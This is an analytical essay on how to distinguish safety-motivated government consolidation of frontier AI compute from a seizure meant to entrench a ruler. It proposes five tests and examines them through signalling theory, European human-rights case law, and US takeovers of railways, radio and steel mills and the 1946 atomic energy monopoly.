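# How to tell safety-motivated consolidation of frontier AI compute from a seizure meant to entrench a ruler

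## What consolidating frontier compute means, and five tests of its purpose

Frontier compute means the largest clusters of AI chips, which can train or run the most capable AI models. A handful of private companies own most of it. Governments, researchers and politicians have proposed putting it under a single authority, usually citing safety or national security. Consolidation here means bringing compute or models that several parties controlled under one authority, whether by ownership, order or pooling.

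A government might consolidate frontier compute because it fears what the models could do if they were misused or if no one controlled them. A ruler might also do it for entrenchment, which means becoming much harder to remove by elections, courts or rivals, and can give exactly the same safety reasons. Five questions help tell the two apart. Whom does the takeover target? Do the owners get due process? When does the power end? Can rivals oversee it? Do the opposition and the universities still have access to capable AI afterwards?

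### Chips, weights and why a few clusters matter

A developer trains a model by running a vast number of calculations over text, images and other data. This produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, even without the developer's permission.

Weights and chips are very different to guard or seize. Weights are a file, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. A frontier cluster fills whole buildings, draws about as much power as a city and needs chips that only a few firms can make, so a state can find it, count it and guard it. Compute also determines how much work a model can do. Weights that serve a few users on a small machine can run on a frontier cluster as many thousands of simultaneous copies, each on a separate task.

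Many developers rent their clusters from big cloud companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, describes these companies as possible "quasi-regulators", because training, deployment and security monitoring all run through them. A government that can direct two or three of them may be able to consolidate frontier compute without acting directly on any AI developer.

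### The ladder of state control

A state can nationalize companies in stages rather than all at once. The early stages are usually called soft nationalization, in which the state uses orders, contracts and conditions to gain more control over companies that stay privately owned.

The least intrusive step is to require reporting. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of their large clusters with the government, but left the companies in control of their models and clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give defense orders priority and allocate materials, services and facilities.

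The next rung is conditional permission, where a company needs the state's agreement to train, release or sell a model. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. An executive order from around the same time stops just short of this rung. It rejects licensing and sets up a voluntary channel through which developers can give the government 30 days of access before release. The Cairo Review says several AI executives reportedly now regard early access as expected of them, so the channel may soon stop being voluntary in practice.

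On the third rung, the state becomes a privileged customer, with priority access and classified work. Anthropic put its Claude models into classified government systems, and the National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military use arose at this stage.

Compulsory pooling is a bigger step. The owners keep their title, but the state runs their clusters as one system and decides what the clusters are used for. The United States has not done this with AI, but it did with the railways in the First World War. The biggest step is state ownership of a company, its clusters or its weights. Washington has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, President Trump raised the idea of public stakes in AI companies in June 2026, and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential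 nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence.

A higher rung does not always give a government more power. A small shareholding without votes gives it less control than a veto over releases does. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can steer private AI companies through licensing, procurement, compute allocation and party channels, and so has little need to seize them. It judges that the United States is not close to formal nationalization but that soft nationalization is already under way, and may advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. Such control could help entrench a ruler, because one who can grant permission to one company and withhold it from another has leverage over both. A measure improvised in a crisis may also bypass the legislature, which could have attached conditions to it.

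### The case for one authority, and the fear of it

The safety case has three parts, and each has an obvious reply.

The first concerns theft. A company with thousands of staff and millions of customers will struggle to keep a file from a determined foreign intelligence service. A state has secure sites, security clearances and counter-intelligence officers, and fewer copies in fewer places are easier to guard. But keeping everything in one place also gives attackers a single target, and one disloyal insider could steal it all.

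Consolidation also affects the race between companies. Each developer may want to test its models for longer but fear that a competitor will release first. Putting them under one authority removes that competition, but only within one country. The Cairo Review warns that Washington and Beijing each read the other's soft nationalization as militarization, so a domestic merger could speed up a race between states.

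Finally, someone has to be able to stop AI development if a training run starts to look dangerous. Five independent companies would each have to decide to stop, while a single authority could halt everything with one order. But if that authority prefers to continue, nobody else can slow development down.

Some developers have conceded part of this case through their actions. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the general public and gave it to selected organisations responsible for critical software. In doing so, it accepted that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That leads easily to the question of why a company should decide how such models are released.

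Consolidating frontier compute could help entrench a ruler because capable AI could do much of the work for which rulers have always needed many people. Soldiers, police, censors, clerks and tax officials can refuse orders, leak or work slowly, and their reluctance has helped limit abuse. A ruler who alone controlled the frontier clusters would need fewer people to agree, could watch the population more closely, and could deny the same tools to everyone else.

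Consolidating compute for safety and seizing it to entrench a ruler can involve much the same design. Secrecy that protects weights from spies also hides abuse from voters, and a single command can stop a dangerous training run or cut off an opposition newspaper's access. An outside observer therefore often cannot tell from the design which purpose it serves.

### Why a stated motive settles little

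*The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) addresses a general version of this problem. It is mainly about a well-meaning president whom the public refuses to trust, but its diagnosis applies just as well when the public trusts a president with bad motives. An executive with bad motives "will just mimic the statements" of one with good motives, and outsiders lack the information to tell which is which.

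Suppose there are two kinds of ruler. A guardian wants the takeover for safety, an entrencher wants it to stay in power, and the public cannot see which kind it has. Either can say "this is for safety" with almost no downside, so both say it, and the statement doesn't help the public tell them apart.

Waiting for results does not help much either. Posner and Vermeule point out that if no terrorist attack comes before the next election, voters cannot tell whether the president chose well, got lucky or used far harsher measures than the danger required. The absence of an AI catastrophe is just as hard to interpret.

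An act helps distinguish the good type from the bad type if it is harder for the bad type to do. Michael Spence set out this idea in 1973 in the economics of hiring. Posner and Vermeule use the example of a furniture maker looking for keen employees. Every applicant claims to love carpentry, so the claim isn't useful evidence. Finishing a training course in carpentry is better evidence, because people who love carpentry would enjoy the course more than those who don't.

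For a takeover of compute, the condition takes two lines of algebra. Let *v* be what the takeover is worth to a ruler and *c* what some constraint on it would cost that ruler, with G for the guardian and E for the entrencher. Each goes ahead only if the takeover is worth more than the constraint costs. The constraint separates them when

*v*(G) > *c*(G) and *v*(E) < *c*(E).

In words, the safety-minded ruler would still want the takeover under that constraint, and the entrencher would not.

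Many constraints fail this condition. A promise to publish an annual report is so light that both the guardian and the entrencher would accept it. Both would refuse a duty to post the weights on the open internet, because it would ruin the entrencher's plan and also the guardian's, which is to keep the weights safe. We couldn't tell them apart by either response. Whether light or severe, a constraint has to hurt the entrencher's purpose while leaving the guardian's mostly intact.

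Real constraints will separate guardians from entrenchers imperfectly, but a ruler's response to one can still be evidence. Suppose an observer initially thinks the two kinds of ruler are equally likely, and believes that nine guardians in ten would accept a certain constraint but only three entrenchers in ten would. Acceptance would then shift the odds to three to one in favour of a guardian, while refusal would shift them to seven to one in favour of an entrencher, so refusal is the stronger evidence in this example.

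Presidents have sent such signals. Franklin Roosevelt put two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the War and Navy Departments. They had inside information and could have blown the whistle if war strategy strayed too far from what they took to be the public interest. Posner and Vermeule also imagine George W. Bush promising, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, not to invade unless an independent commission found substantial evidence of banned weapons. Bush would have kept the legal power to invade anyway, but breaking the promise would have done him serious political damage. Even good rulers give up some control over policy when they send signals like these.

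However, a ruler can take a promise back. An executive order binds the president while it is in force, and courts may enforce it, but the president can repeal it if the damage to reputation is bearable. That damage depends on a free press and on elections the ruler could lose. A ruler who seeks entrenchment and expects to have weakened both by the time the promise falls due risks little by signing it today. A constraint is therefore better evidence if it restricts the ruler early, or if only someone else can lift it.

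Who chose the constraint also matters. If a legislature forces inspections on an unwilling ruler, the inspections limit what the ruler can do but reveal nothing about the ruler's motives. The ruler's response to them, such as giving inspectors access or withholding documents, does provide evidence of those motives.

### Schmitt, Rossiter and the Strasbourg court

Long before AI was a concern, lawyers and political scientists asked whether a given emergency power would protect a constitution or replace it.

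Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, drew the basic distinction between commissarial and sovereign dictators in *Dictatorship* (1921). A commissarial dictator is commissioned by an existing authority to deal with a particular danger, and may suspend parts of the law to do so but cannot replace the order that issued the commission. The model is the dictator of the early Roman Republic, whom a consul named for a set task and who served six months at most. A sovereign dictator claims to act for a constitution that does not exist yet, so no existing body is entitled to end the job. Schmitt's example was the National Convention in revolutionary France. The two types differ in who can dismiss the dictator and in whether the existing order survives. The distinction's weakness is that a commission can change character while it runs, as it did with Julius Caesar, who by 44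 BC held the old Roman title for life.

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter turned the distinction into something like a checklist. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he studied emergency government in Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States, concluded that democracies sometimes need it, and ended with eleven criteria. The people who will hold emergency power should not decide when it begins or ends, and the arrangements for ending it should be in place from the start. Its use should follow legal forms, go no further than the crisis requires and have no permanent effects. People from every part of the citizenry that supports the constitution should help run the emergency government, and they should be held accountable for what they did. Afterwards, the country should return as fully as possible to the way it was before. Applying these criteria doesn't require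 knowing a ruler's motives, and a legislature could write most of them into a statute.

The European Court of Human Rights has to judge governments' motives. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict many rights for certain purposes, such as investigating crime, but Article 18 forbids them to use those restrictions "for any purpose other than those for which they have been prescribed". This is probably the closest thing in existing law to a test for pretext, a lawful-sounding reason that hides the real one.

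In an early case, Russian prosecutors jailed Vladimir Gusinskiy for three days in June 2000 on suspicion of fraud. He controlled Media Most, the owner of the television channel NTV, and was in a dispute over debts with Gazprom, the state-controlled gas monopoly. While he was in jail, the acting press minister offered to drop the charges if he sold Media Most to Gazprom at a price Gazprom would set, according to the judgment, which a German law journal reprinted as HRRS's *Gusinskiy v. Russland* (2004). The parties signed the deal in July, and the minister also signed an annex that promised an end to the prosecution. Six days later the investigator closed the case, citing the transfer of the shares to a state-controlled company as one reason. Gusinskiy went abroad and Media Most refused to honour the deal. Prosecutors then opened a new case. In April 2001 Gazprom forcibly occupied NTV's headquarters,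 as the Committee to Protect Journalists recounts in CPJ's *European Court of Human Rights condemns Russia in media case*.

The judges accepted that the government had a genuine ground for the detention, since the evidence of fraud could satisfy an objective observer. They still found a breach of Article 18, because the government had also used the detention for commercial bargaining.

In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights asked only whether the detention served some improper purpose in addition to the proper one. Applied literally, that test would condemn much of ordinary government, since politicians rarely act from a single motive. The Court's Grand Chamber changed the rule in 2017, in *Merabishvili v. Georgia*, and Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog on the Court's work, called the result "an entirely new standard" for cases of mixed purposes. A government with both a proper and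 an improper purpose now commits a breach only if the improper one is predominant. The Court's *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) describes the predominant purpose as the one that "truly actuated the authorities".

Vano Merabishvili was a former prime minister of Georgia and led the main opposition party. After a change of government, prosecutors had him detained on charges that included embezzlement and abuse of authority. The Court found no evidence of an improper purpose during nearly the first seven months of his detention. Then one night officials covertly took him from his cell to the chief prosecutor, who asked about the death of another former prime minister and the finances of the former president, Mikheil Saakashvili. By then the original reasons for detention had weakened. The Court concluded that the predominant purpose had changed from investigating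 crimes to extracting information, and found a breach. It was not persuaded by the larger allegation that the government had jailed him mainly to remove an opponent from politics, although it called the suspicion understandable.

The Court also changed its approach to evidence. Applicants had previously needed direct proof of the hidden purpose, such as a written agreement, which Verfassungsblog (2017), a blog on constitutional law, described as exceptionally difficult to supply. Judges now also consider context, the sequence of events, and whether the case fits a pattern of targeting certain people. They can draw inferences when only the government has the relevant information and it refuses to produce it. The Court still requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a mixed motive is not enough. In a 2013 case about the owners of the Yukos oil company, the Court accepted that some Russian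 officials might have had a hidden agenda but still found no breach.

Not all of this transfers to frontier compute. The United States is not a party to the Convention, and Article 18 applies only in combination with another Convention right, though that can be the right to property. In 2021 the Court applied the article to Azerbaijan's freezing of the bank accounts of a human rights lawyer and a legal-aid group. *Merabishvili* is also relevant to any takeover that lasts, because an honest purpose at the start does not show that the purpose is still honest in the seventh month.

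### The five tests

The tests below use only those observable features from these older sources that plausibly meet the costly-signal condition. A takeover can pass some tests and fail others.

| Test | It passes if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Who is targeted | The rule covers every cluster above a stated size, including those of the ruler's allies | The rule names critics or rivals, or its exemptions spare everyone else |
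| Due process | Owners get notice, reasons, a chance to answer, an independent court and compensation | The seizure comes first, the reasons stay secret and no court can reverse it |
| End date | The power lapses on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it | There is no date, or the holder of the power decides when the danger is over |
| Oversight by rivals | People who would lose from abuse, such as opposition parties or other states, can inspect or veto | The ruler appoints every inspector and can dismiss them |
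| Survival of opposition and academic access | Opposition parties, journalists and universities can still use capable models and compute on published terms | Access depends on the ruler's favour, or critics lose it |

An owner's support for the government doesn't make a cluster safer. A government consolidating compute for safety therefore gives up little by including its supporters, while one trying to entrench itself would have to weaken the people who keep it in power. General wording isn't enough to pass this test, because a drafter can set a threshold that only one company meets. The European Court of Human Rights looks at who is actually harmed. In *Selahattin Demirtaş v. Turkey (no. 2)* (2020), the applicant, a pro-Kurdish opposition leader, had lost parliamentary immunity under a constitutional amendment that applied to every member with a prosecution request pending. The Court looked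 at which politicians were then detained and, according to its own summary, saw a pattern of targeting dissenting voices.

Due process takes time, which a government acting for safety may not have if model weights are leaking. A reasonable version lets the state act at once and holds the hearing a few days later. The hearing is the main danger to a ruler seeking entrenchment, because a judge may ask for the evidence. Having someone independent set the compensation also removes the profit from a seizure, unlike in Gusinskiy's case, where the buyer was going to set the price.

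The end date comes from Schmitt's commission and Rossiter's demand for an ending written in at the start. Its usual legal form is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A guardian can ask for renewal with evidence that the danger remains, while an entrencher has to win a vote when the opposition may be stronger. AI complicates this because officials may have copied the model weights, and they would still have the copies after the state returned the chips and the original weights. An end date therefore needs rules for what happens to copies, and someone outside the government has to check that they were followed.

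Oversight has to come from rivals because ordinary legislative oversight is weakest when it is most needed. Posner and Vermeule observe that a legislature run by the president's own party readily hands over broad powers and then rarely investigates how the president uses them. On security matters, legislators often lack the raw information, and a bad executive can refuse to share it on grounds of secrecy just as easily as a good one. American law offers a partial remedy by letting a minority of members on certain congressional committees request documents from the executive, though not privileged ones. For frontier compute, the test would require more than document requests. Opposition members or foreign inspectors would need clearance to see the clusters and the logs of what ran on them.

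Access for the opposition and universities is the hardest test to judge, since a guardian may have good reason to keep the most dangerous capabilities even from academics. The test is whether the ruler's critics get access on the same terms as the ruler's supporters, and whether outside researchers get enough access to check the official account of the danger. They don't need the same access as the government. An entrencher has the most to lose from such checks. If opposition parties spend the whole emergency without tools that the governing party uses every day, the election after the end date will not be the fair contest that Rossiter's return to normal conditions depends on.

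## American railways, radio stations and steel mills: seizures that were given back

The United States government took over the country's railways and radio stations during the First World War, and most of its steel mills during the Korean War. The railways went back to their owners after 26 months and the steel mills after 55 days. Returning the radio stations went less smoothly because the Navy bought many of those it controlled and asked Congress to make its monopoly permanent. None of the three takeovers looks like an attempt to keep a president in office, so they are better evidence of what makes an emergency power end than of how a ruler trying to entrench himself would behave.

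### The railways, 1917 to 1920

The railways could not cope with wartime traffic, and service almost stopped in the severe winter of 1917–18, according to the encyclopedia entry *Railroad Control Act 40 Stat. 451 (1918)*. President Woodrow Wilson announced a takeover on 26 December 1917, and it took effect two days later. In August 1916, while the country was still neutral, Congress had passed an Army spending act that gave the president the power to take over transport systems in wartime.

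Wilson put William McAdoo, his Treasury Secretary and son-in-law, in charge, but experienced railway managers still ran the trains. According to the magazine Financial History (2024), McAdoo told them to set aside their loyalty to their own companies. The network they ran for the government included 185 major systems and hundreds of small lines.

Congress settled the terms a few months later, in the Federal Control Act of 21 March 1918. The U.S. Congress (1918) allowed the president to guarantee each railway a yearly payment, *P*, of up to its average operating income, *I*, over the three years to 30 June 1917:

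*P* ≤ (*I*(1915) + *I*(1916) + *I*(1917)) / 3.

Suppose a railway had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years. It could get up to $10 million a year. If it earned $13 million under federal control, the government kept the other $3 million, and if it earned only $6 million, the government covered the shortfall.

The Interstate Commerce Commission, which already regulated railway rates, calculated the average, rather than the president. A company that disliked the government's offer could take up to 90 per cent of the estimated sum immediately and argue about the rest before three referees appointed by the Commission. If that did not settle the dispute, either side could go to the Court of Claims, which had to hear these cases quickly. The government also had to return each railway in about as good repair as when it took control.

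Federal control could last for the war and a "reasonable time" of up to 21 months afterwards. The act described itself as emergency legislation and stated that it settled nothing about who should own or control the railways in future.

The 21 months ran from the day the president proclaimed that the countries had exchanged ratifications of the peace treaty. The Senate refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles, and no president proclaimed a separate peace with Germany until November 1921, so on a literal reading the deadline would have been August 1923. Wilson instead used a clause that let him return the railways whenever he liked, and chose 1 March 1920. History.com's *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads* overstates the deadline's role by presenting the return as a consequence of it.

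In December 1918 McAdoo asked Congress for five more years of federal control, until January 1924, arguing that 21 months of peace was too short to give unified operation a fair trial. Congress did not grant the extension. In February 1920 it passed a law on how the railways would work in private hands, and the owners got them back on 1 March.

McAdoo's office had also acquired control over the distribution of coal, and officials were unsure whether that power would lapse when the government handed back the railways. Wilson (1920) extended it in *Executive Order 3235* a day before the handover.

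### The Navy's attempt to keep radio

In 1917 radio mostly carried Morse code, much of it between ships and the shore. The dominant company was American Marconi, a subsidiary of a British firm. Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, had two serious worries: nearby stations drowned each other out, and a foreign-controlled company ran links that the fleet might need in a war. The second worry had some basis. When the US Shipping Board asked American Marconi to swear that Americans owned more than half its stock, the company could not, according to *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, a chapter of a retired captain's history of naval communications (Howeth, 1963).

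Daniels already wanted a permanent monopoly before the country was at war. In December 1916 he recommended that Congress buy every commercial station within two years and license no new ones. Joshua Alexander, who chaired the House committee on merchant shipping, introduced a bill that would have greatly widened government control. The 1912 radio law let the president close or take over stations only in time of "war or public peril or disaster", and the bill dropped that condition. The committee held hearings in January 1917, but the break with Germany interrupted them and the bill stalled.

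On 30 March 1917, a week before the United States declared war, Daniels drafted another appeal. He marked the letter "Do not send", and it is in the Navy's archive as *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917). In it he called radio a natural government monopoly and wrote that "control, to be effective, must be absolute."

The war gave Daniels that control for a while. On 6 April 1917 Wilson signed *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), reproduced by the State Department's Office of the Historian. It directed the government to take over the stations the Navy needed, allowed it to close all the others, and left enforcement to Daniels. It had no end date. The Navy took over 59 commercial stations.

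Amateurs had to shut down both their transmitters and their receivers. The Navy ordered owners to take down and seal their aerials, break the ground connection and pack the apparatus away, according to instructions quoted in a newspaper report of 16 April held by Utah Digital Newspapers. The Navy would confiscate the equipment of anyone who refused, and would suspect anyone who kept operating of being an enemy alien. In Buffalo, New York, police and sheriff's deputies helped close more than 300 amateur stations by the middle of the month, according to *Shut Down and Called Up*, a history of amateur radio.

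Universities had no general exemption. According to Davidson of Wisconsin Public Radio, staff at the University of Wisconsin's experimental station 9XM dismantled it as ordered, but the Navy then asked them to reassemble it because it wanted a partner for wireless experiments. The station's connection to Malcolm Hanson, who had worked on it as a student and was training at the Navy's Great Lakes base, may have helped. The Wisconsin Center for Film and Theater Research doubts that Madison would otherwise have been among the few stations allowed to continue. The arrangement benefited science, since 9XM made its first clear transmission of speech in February 1919 during an exchange with the Navy. But a laboratory that stays open because it is useful to the Navy cannot easily question the Navy's reasons for closing the others.

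During the war the Navy also began buying radio stations, which it would still own after its emergency control ended. It acquired the stations of the Federal Telegraph Company and then American Marconi's coastal stations, leaving Marconi only its four high-power ones. Howeth writes that officials cited wartime necessity while also aiming at a peacetime monopoly. By December 1918 the Navy owned all but sixteen of the country's commercial shore stations, according to the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918).

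The fighting stopped in November 1918, and within weeks Alexander's committee was holding hearings on a new version of the bill. The catalogue record for the House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries' *Government Control of Radio Communication* (1918) lists five days of hearings, beginning on 12 December. Daniels described the system the Navy had built and asked Congress to let the Navy keep control of it. The purchases angered some members. Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania told Daniels that the Navy "took over the commercial systems without the consent of Congress" after the committee had refused to approve a purchase.

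On 16 January 1919 the committee unanimously shelved the bill, and it never came back. Accounts differ on why it failed. Howeth stresses the Marconi company, a wireless association that organised support for it, and the elections of November 1918, in which the Republicans, who favoured private industry, won both houses. In his view an amendment had largely satisfied the amateurs. The magazine publisher Gernsback (1919), in *Amateur Radio Restored*, credits the amateurs, whom his Radio League had called to action in December. He was recruiting for the League in the same article, so he had a reason to exaggerate. The election matters, but the new Congress had not yet taken its seats when the old one's committee, still chaired by Alexander, gave up on the bill.

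The Navy was slower to let amateurs back on the air. It allowed them, along with schools and colleges, to listen again from 15 April 1919 but kept the ban on transmitting until 1 October, according to White's *Amateur Radio After World War One (1919-1925)*. *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I*, from the American Radio Relay League, the amateurs' national association, puts their return in November. On either date, they could not transmit for almost a year after the armistice. Their licences had expired in the meantime, so they needed new ones.

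The Navy returned the commercial radio stations it had taken over but not bought. It did so at the start of 1 March 1920, within a minute or so of the railways' return. It kept the stations it owned, and because private companies had few coastal stations left, Congress let the Navy carry commercial messages for two years from June 1920 where there was no adequate private service. Congress extended that permission in 1922 and 1925 and made it permanent in 1927.

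By then, most naval officers no longer wanted the government to run radio, and they helped General Electric set up an American company to do it instead. *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) describes how the new firm, RCA, bought out American Marconi in 1919 and gained a near-monopoly of long-distance radio in the United States. Its rules allowed only American citizens as directors and limited foreign voting stock to 20 per cent. A naval officer attended its board meetings to present the government's views. The Navy had failed to get ownership and settled for something close to what the previous section called soft nationalization.

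### Truman and the steel mills, 1952

In late 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union announced that it would strike when its contracts ran out at the end of the year. At the government's request, it held off for 99 days while a federal board worked on a wage settlement. The companies refused the board's terms unless they could raise prices by more than the government's price controllers would allow. The union then called a strike for 9 April 1952.

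A few hours before a steelworkers' strike was due to start, President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that nearly all weapons needed steel, so a stoppage would endanger the soldiers in Korea, and that granting the price increases the companies wanted would wreck the controls on inflation. The takeover changed little inside the mills, because Sawyer asked the company presidents to keep managing them on behalf of the United States.

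Truman could instead have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which Congress had passed over his veto. It allowed a president to seek a court order delaying a strike like this one for up to 80 days. Truman argued that the union had already waited longer than the act would have required. Congress had considered adding a power of seizure to the act and decided against it, which later counted heavily against him in court.

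The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 9 April a judge refused to block the seizure. Later that month a government lawyer argued before a different judge, David Pine, that only elections and impeachment limited the president's executive power. Pine issued an injunction against the seizure on 30 April, and an appeals court suspended it the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May and began hearing argument on 12 May. On 2 June it ruled against Truman by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman returned the mills that day. The workers then went on strike for 53 days.

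Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president had no power to seize the steel mills because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution had given it to him. Several justices in the majority wrote separately. William Douglas argued that only Congress can authorise a taking, because the government must pay for what it takes and only Congress can provide the money.

Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion, which sorts presidential actions by where Congress stands:

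- **Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its greatest, and anyone challenging it faces a heavy burden.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
- **The action goes against what Congress has expressed or implied.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

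Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. Congress had passed several laws on when the government could take private property, and Truman had followed none of them. The government's lawyers had called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, too slow for the crisis.

The three dissenters, led by Chief Justice Fred Vinson, thought this ignored how serious the emergency was. They also pointed out that Truman had reported the seizure to Congress the morning after and offered to accept its decision. That counts in his favour, since a president trying to escape the legislature would hardly invite it to overrule him. He had also announced in March that he would not run for re-election. But Congress did not vote either way, and the mills would have stayed in government hands as long as it failed to act.

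### The five tests, and what brought the property back

| Test | Railways | Radio | Steel mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is targeted | Pass: control covered the main network and lines competing with it | Mostly pass: the order covered all private stations, though the Navy was most worried about one company | Unclear: the order covered companies in the labour dispute, and Truman publicly blamed them for it |
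| Due process | Pass: a pay formula, referees and a court | Partial: the law promised payment for stations the government used, but amateurs got no hearing | Fail: no statute or hearing beforehand, so the owners had to sue |
| End date | Weak pass: a 21-month limit, but the clock waited for a peace treaty | Fail: no date | Fail: Sawyer decided when the mills were no longer needed |
| Oversight by rivals | Partial: an independent regulator and reports to Congress, but no role set aside for the opposition | Fail: Daniels controlled enforcement | Partial: Truman reported to Congress, but nobody outside the executive had a veto |
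| Opposition and academic access | Little at stake: the public could still use the railways | Fail: private stations and laboratories closed unless the Navy wanted them | Little at stake |

The steel seizure had the weakest legal basis and was also the shortest takeover. It failed the due process test and had no end date, but it was over in less than two months. The railways did best on the tests but stayed under federal control for more than two years. The tests measure how much protection the owners and the public would have if nobody stepped in, so a good result does not predict a short takeover.

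The railways and radio make a useful comparison because the two takeovers happened under the same president and Congress, during the same war. The railway takeover had a detailed statute with a time limit and the radio takeover had an order with no end date, yet both ended on the same night. In both cases an official asked Congress for more time or permanent control and didn't get it. This suggests that Congress, more than any written end date, determined when the takeovers ended. But this is only one pair of cases, and the two decisions were not independent, because the voters who turned against government control of radio in 1918 had turned against government control in general.

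The legal text did affect what the owners got back. The Federal Control Act treated federal control of the railways as a kind of lease, under which the government had to pay rent, keep the property in repair and return it at the end. No comparable rule stopped the Navy from turning temporary control of radio stations into ownership, so it never returned much of the network. A government could likewise keep copied model weights after its temporary control ended.

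Written law also gave Congress and the courts a basis for checking seizures. Daniels needed a new statute to keep the radio stations in peacetime because the 1912 law allowed takeovers only in an emergency. If the Alexander bill had passed in early 1917, he could have kept them without further approval, and the committee would have had no bill to shelve in 1919. In the steel case, several justices relied on the fact that Congress had considered a power of seizure and left it out of the law.

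But somebody still had to use those laws. Roosevelt or Truman had appointed all nine justices who heard the steel case. Two of Truman's four appointees voted against him, including Tom Clark, his former attorney general. Truman then obeyed, although he thought the ruling was wrong. With less independent judges, or a president willing to ignore the court, the same laws could have led to a different outcome. Jackson had little faith that a court could restrain a president alone, and wrote that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

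His categories also imply that courts can help least when a president acts with Congress's permission. A president who took over AI companies under a broad existing statute would claim to have that permission, as Wilson did with the railways. If Congress had given McAdoo his five extra years, a railway owner could still have sued over the rent, but would have had little chance of getting the railway back.

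## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946: a government monopoly with no end date

In 1946 Congress gave the federal government a peacetime monopoly, with no end date, over the materials for atomic bombs, the plants that made them and most of the information about them. Congress had refused to give the Navy this kind of power over radio. Companies could not own a nuclear power plant until 1954, or the fuel inside it until 1964, and much of the law's secrecy rules are still in force. Yet the opposition party won the congressional elections three months after the law passed, and the presidency changed parties in 1953.

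### What the government took and what it paid for

Most of the property already belonged to the government, because the Army's Manhattan Project had built the bomb plants with public money during the war. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress moved the plants and the bombs to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Act therefore did more to stop a private nuclear industry from starting than to take one from its owners.

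The Commission became the owner of all fissionable material in the country, which meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else it judged able to release large amounts of energy through a nuclear chain reaction. A laboratory could keep a sample with permission but could not own it, even if it had made the sample. The Commission also owned every plant that could produce enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time, although companies could run these plants under contract. Private owners could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer the ore, and the Commission could requisition it.

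Congress revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and banned new ones. If a patent was essential for other uses of atomic energy, the Commission could let licensed companies use it for a reasonable royalty.

Owners had a right to "just compensation" for what the government took, but the Commission set the amount. An owner who thought the amount too low received half of it and could sue for more. This was less generous than the 90 per cent that railway owners could take at once. Inventors had to apply to a board of the Commission's own employees, though they could appeal to a federal court.

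Congress was strictest about information. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. The definition applied no matter who had produced the data, so it could cover a physicist's private calculations. Anyone who shared restricted data to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment, but only if the jury recommended it. In 1979 the government used the successor to these rules to get a temporary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that was about to publish an article, compiled from public sources, on how the hydrogen bomb works.

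President Truman justified the monopoly on safety grounds. In a February 1946 letter (Truman Library, 1946), he argued that the monopoly's disadvantages were small compared with the danger of letting anyone but the government own or produce fissionable materials. He also asked Congress to protect "genuine freedom to conduct independent research".

### The May-Johnson bill and the McMahon bill

The War Department wrote the first bill. In 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, discussed a draft that reserved four of the governing commission's nine seats for Army and Navy officers. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of the country's wartime research, wanted only civilians on the commission.

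Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill in October 1945. It still allowed officers to hold the two most powerful posts in some circumstances, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. May, whose committee handled the bill in the House, held a single day of hearings. Scientists who had worked on the bomb in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, campaigned against the bill. They warned in a petition that the new commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review" because its security rules could hide the policies people might want to criticise, an objection that applies to a civilian agency too.

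May agreed to a second day of hearings, and Truman soon withdrew his support for the bill. The museum credits the scientists and the public pressure they stirred up. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, which includes a history of how Congress oversaw atomic energy, says the bill would have made it hard for the president to remove the people in charge, and the White House did not want to lose that authority. Both accounts may be right. If the second is, a president's wish to keep control helped produce the civilian agency.

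Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced a competing bill in December. It also proposed a government monopoly, so the two bills differed mainly over who would run it and how much freedom scientists would have. McMahon wanted full-time civilian commissioners and more openness about research. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, objected to the bill's weak security provisions and the small role it gave the military, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

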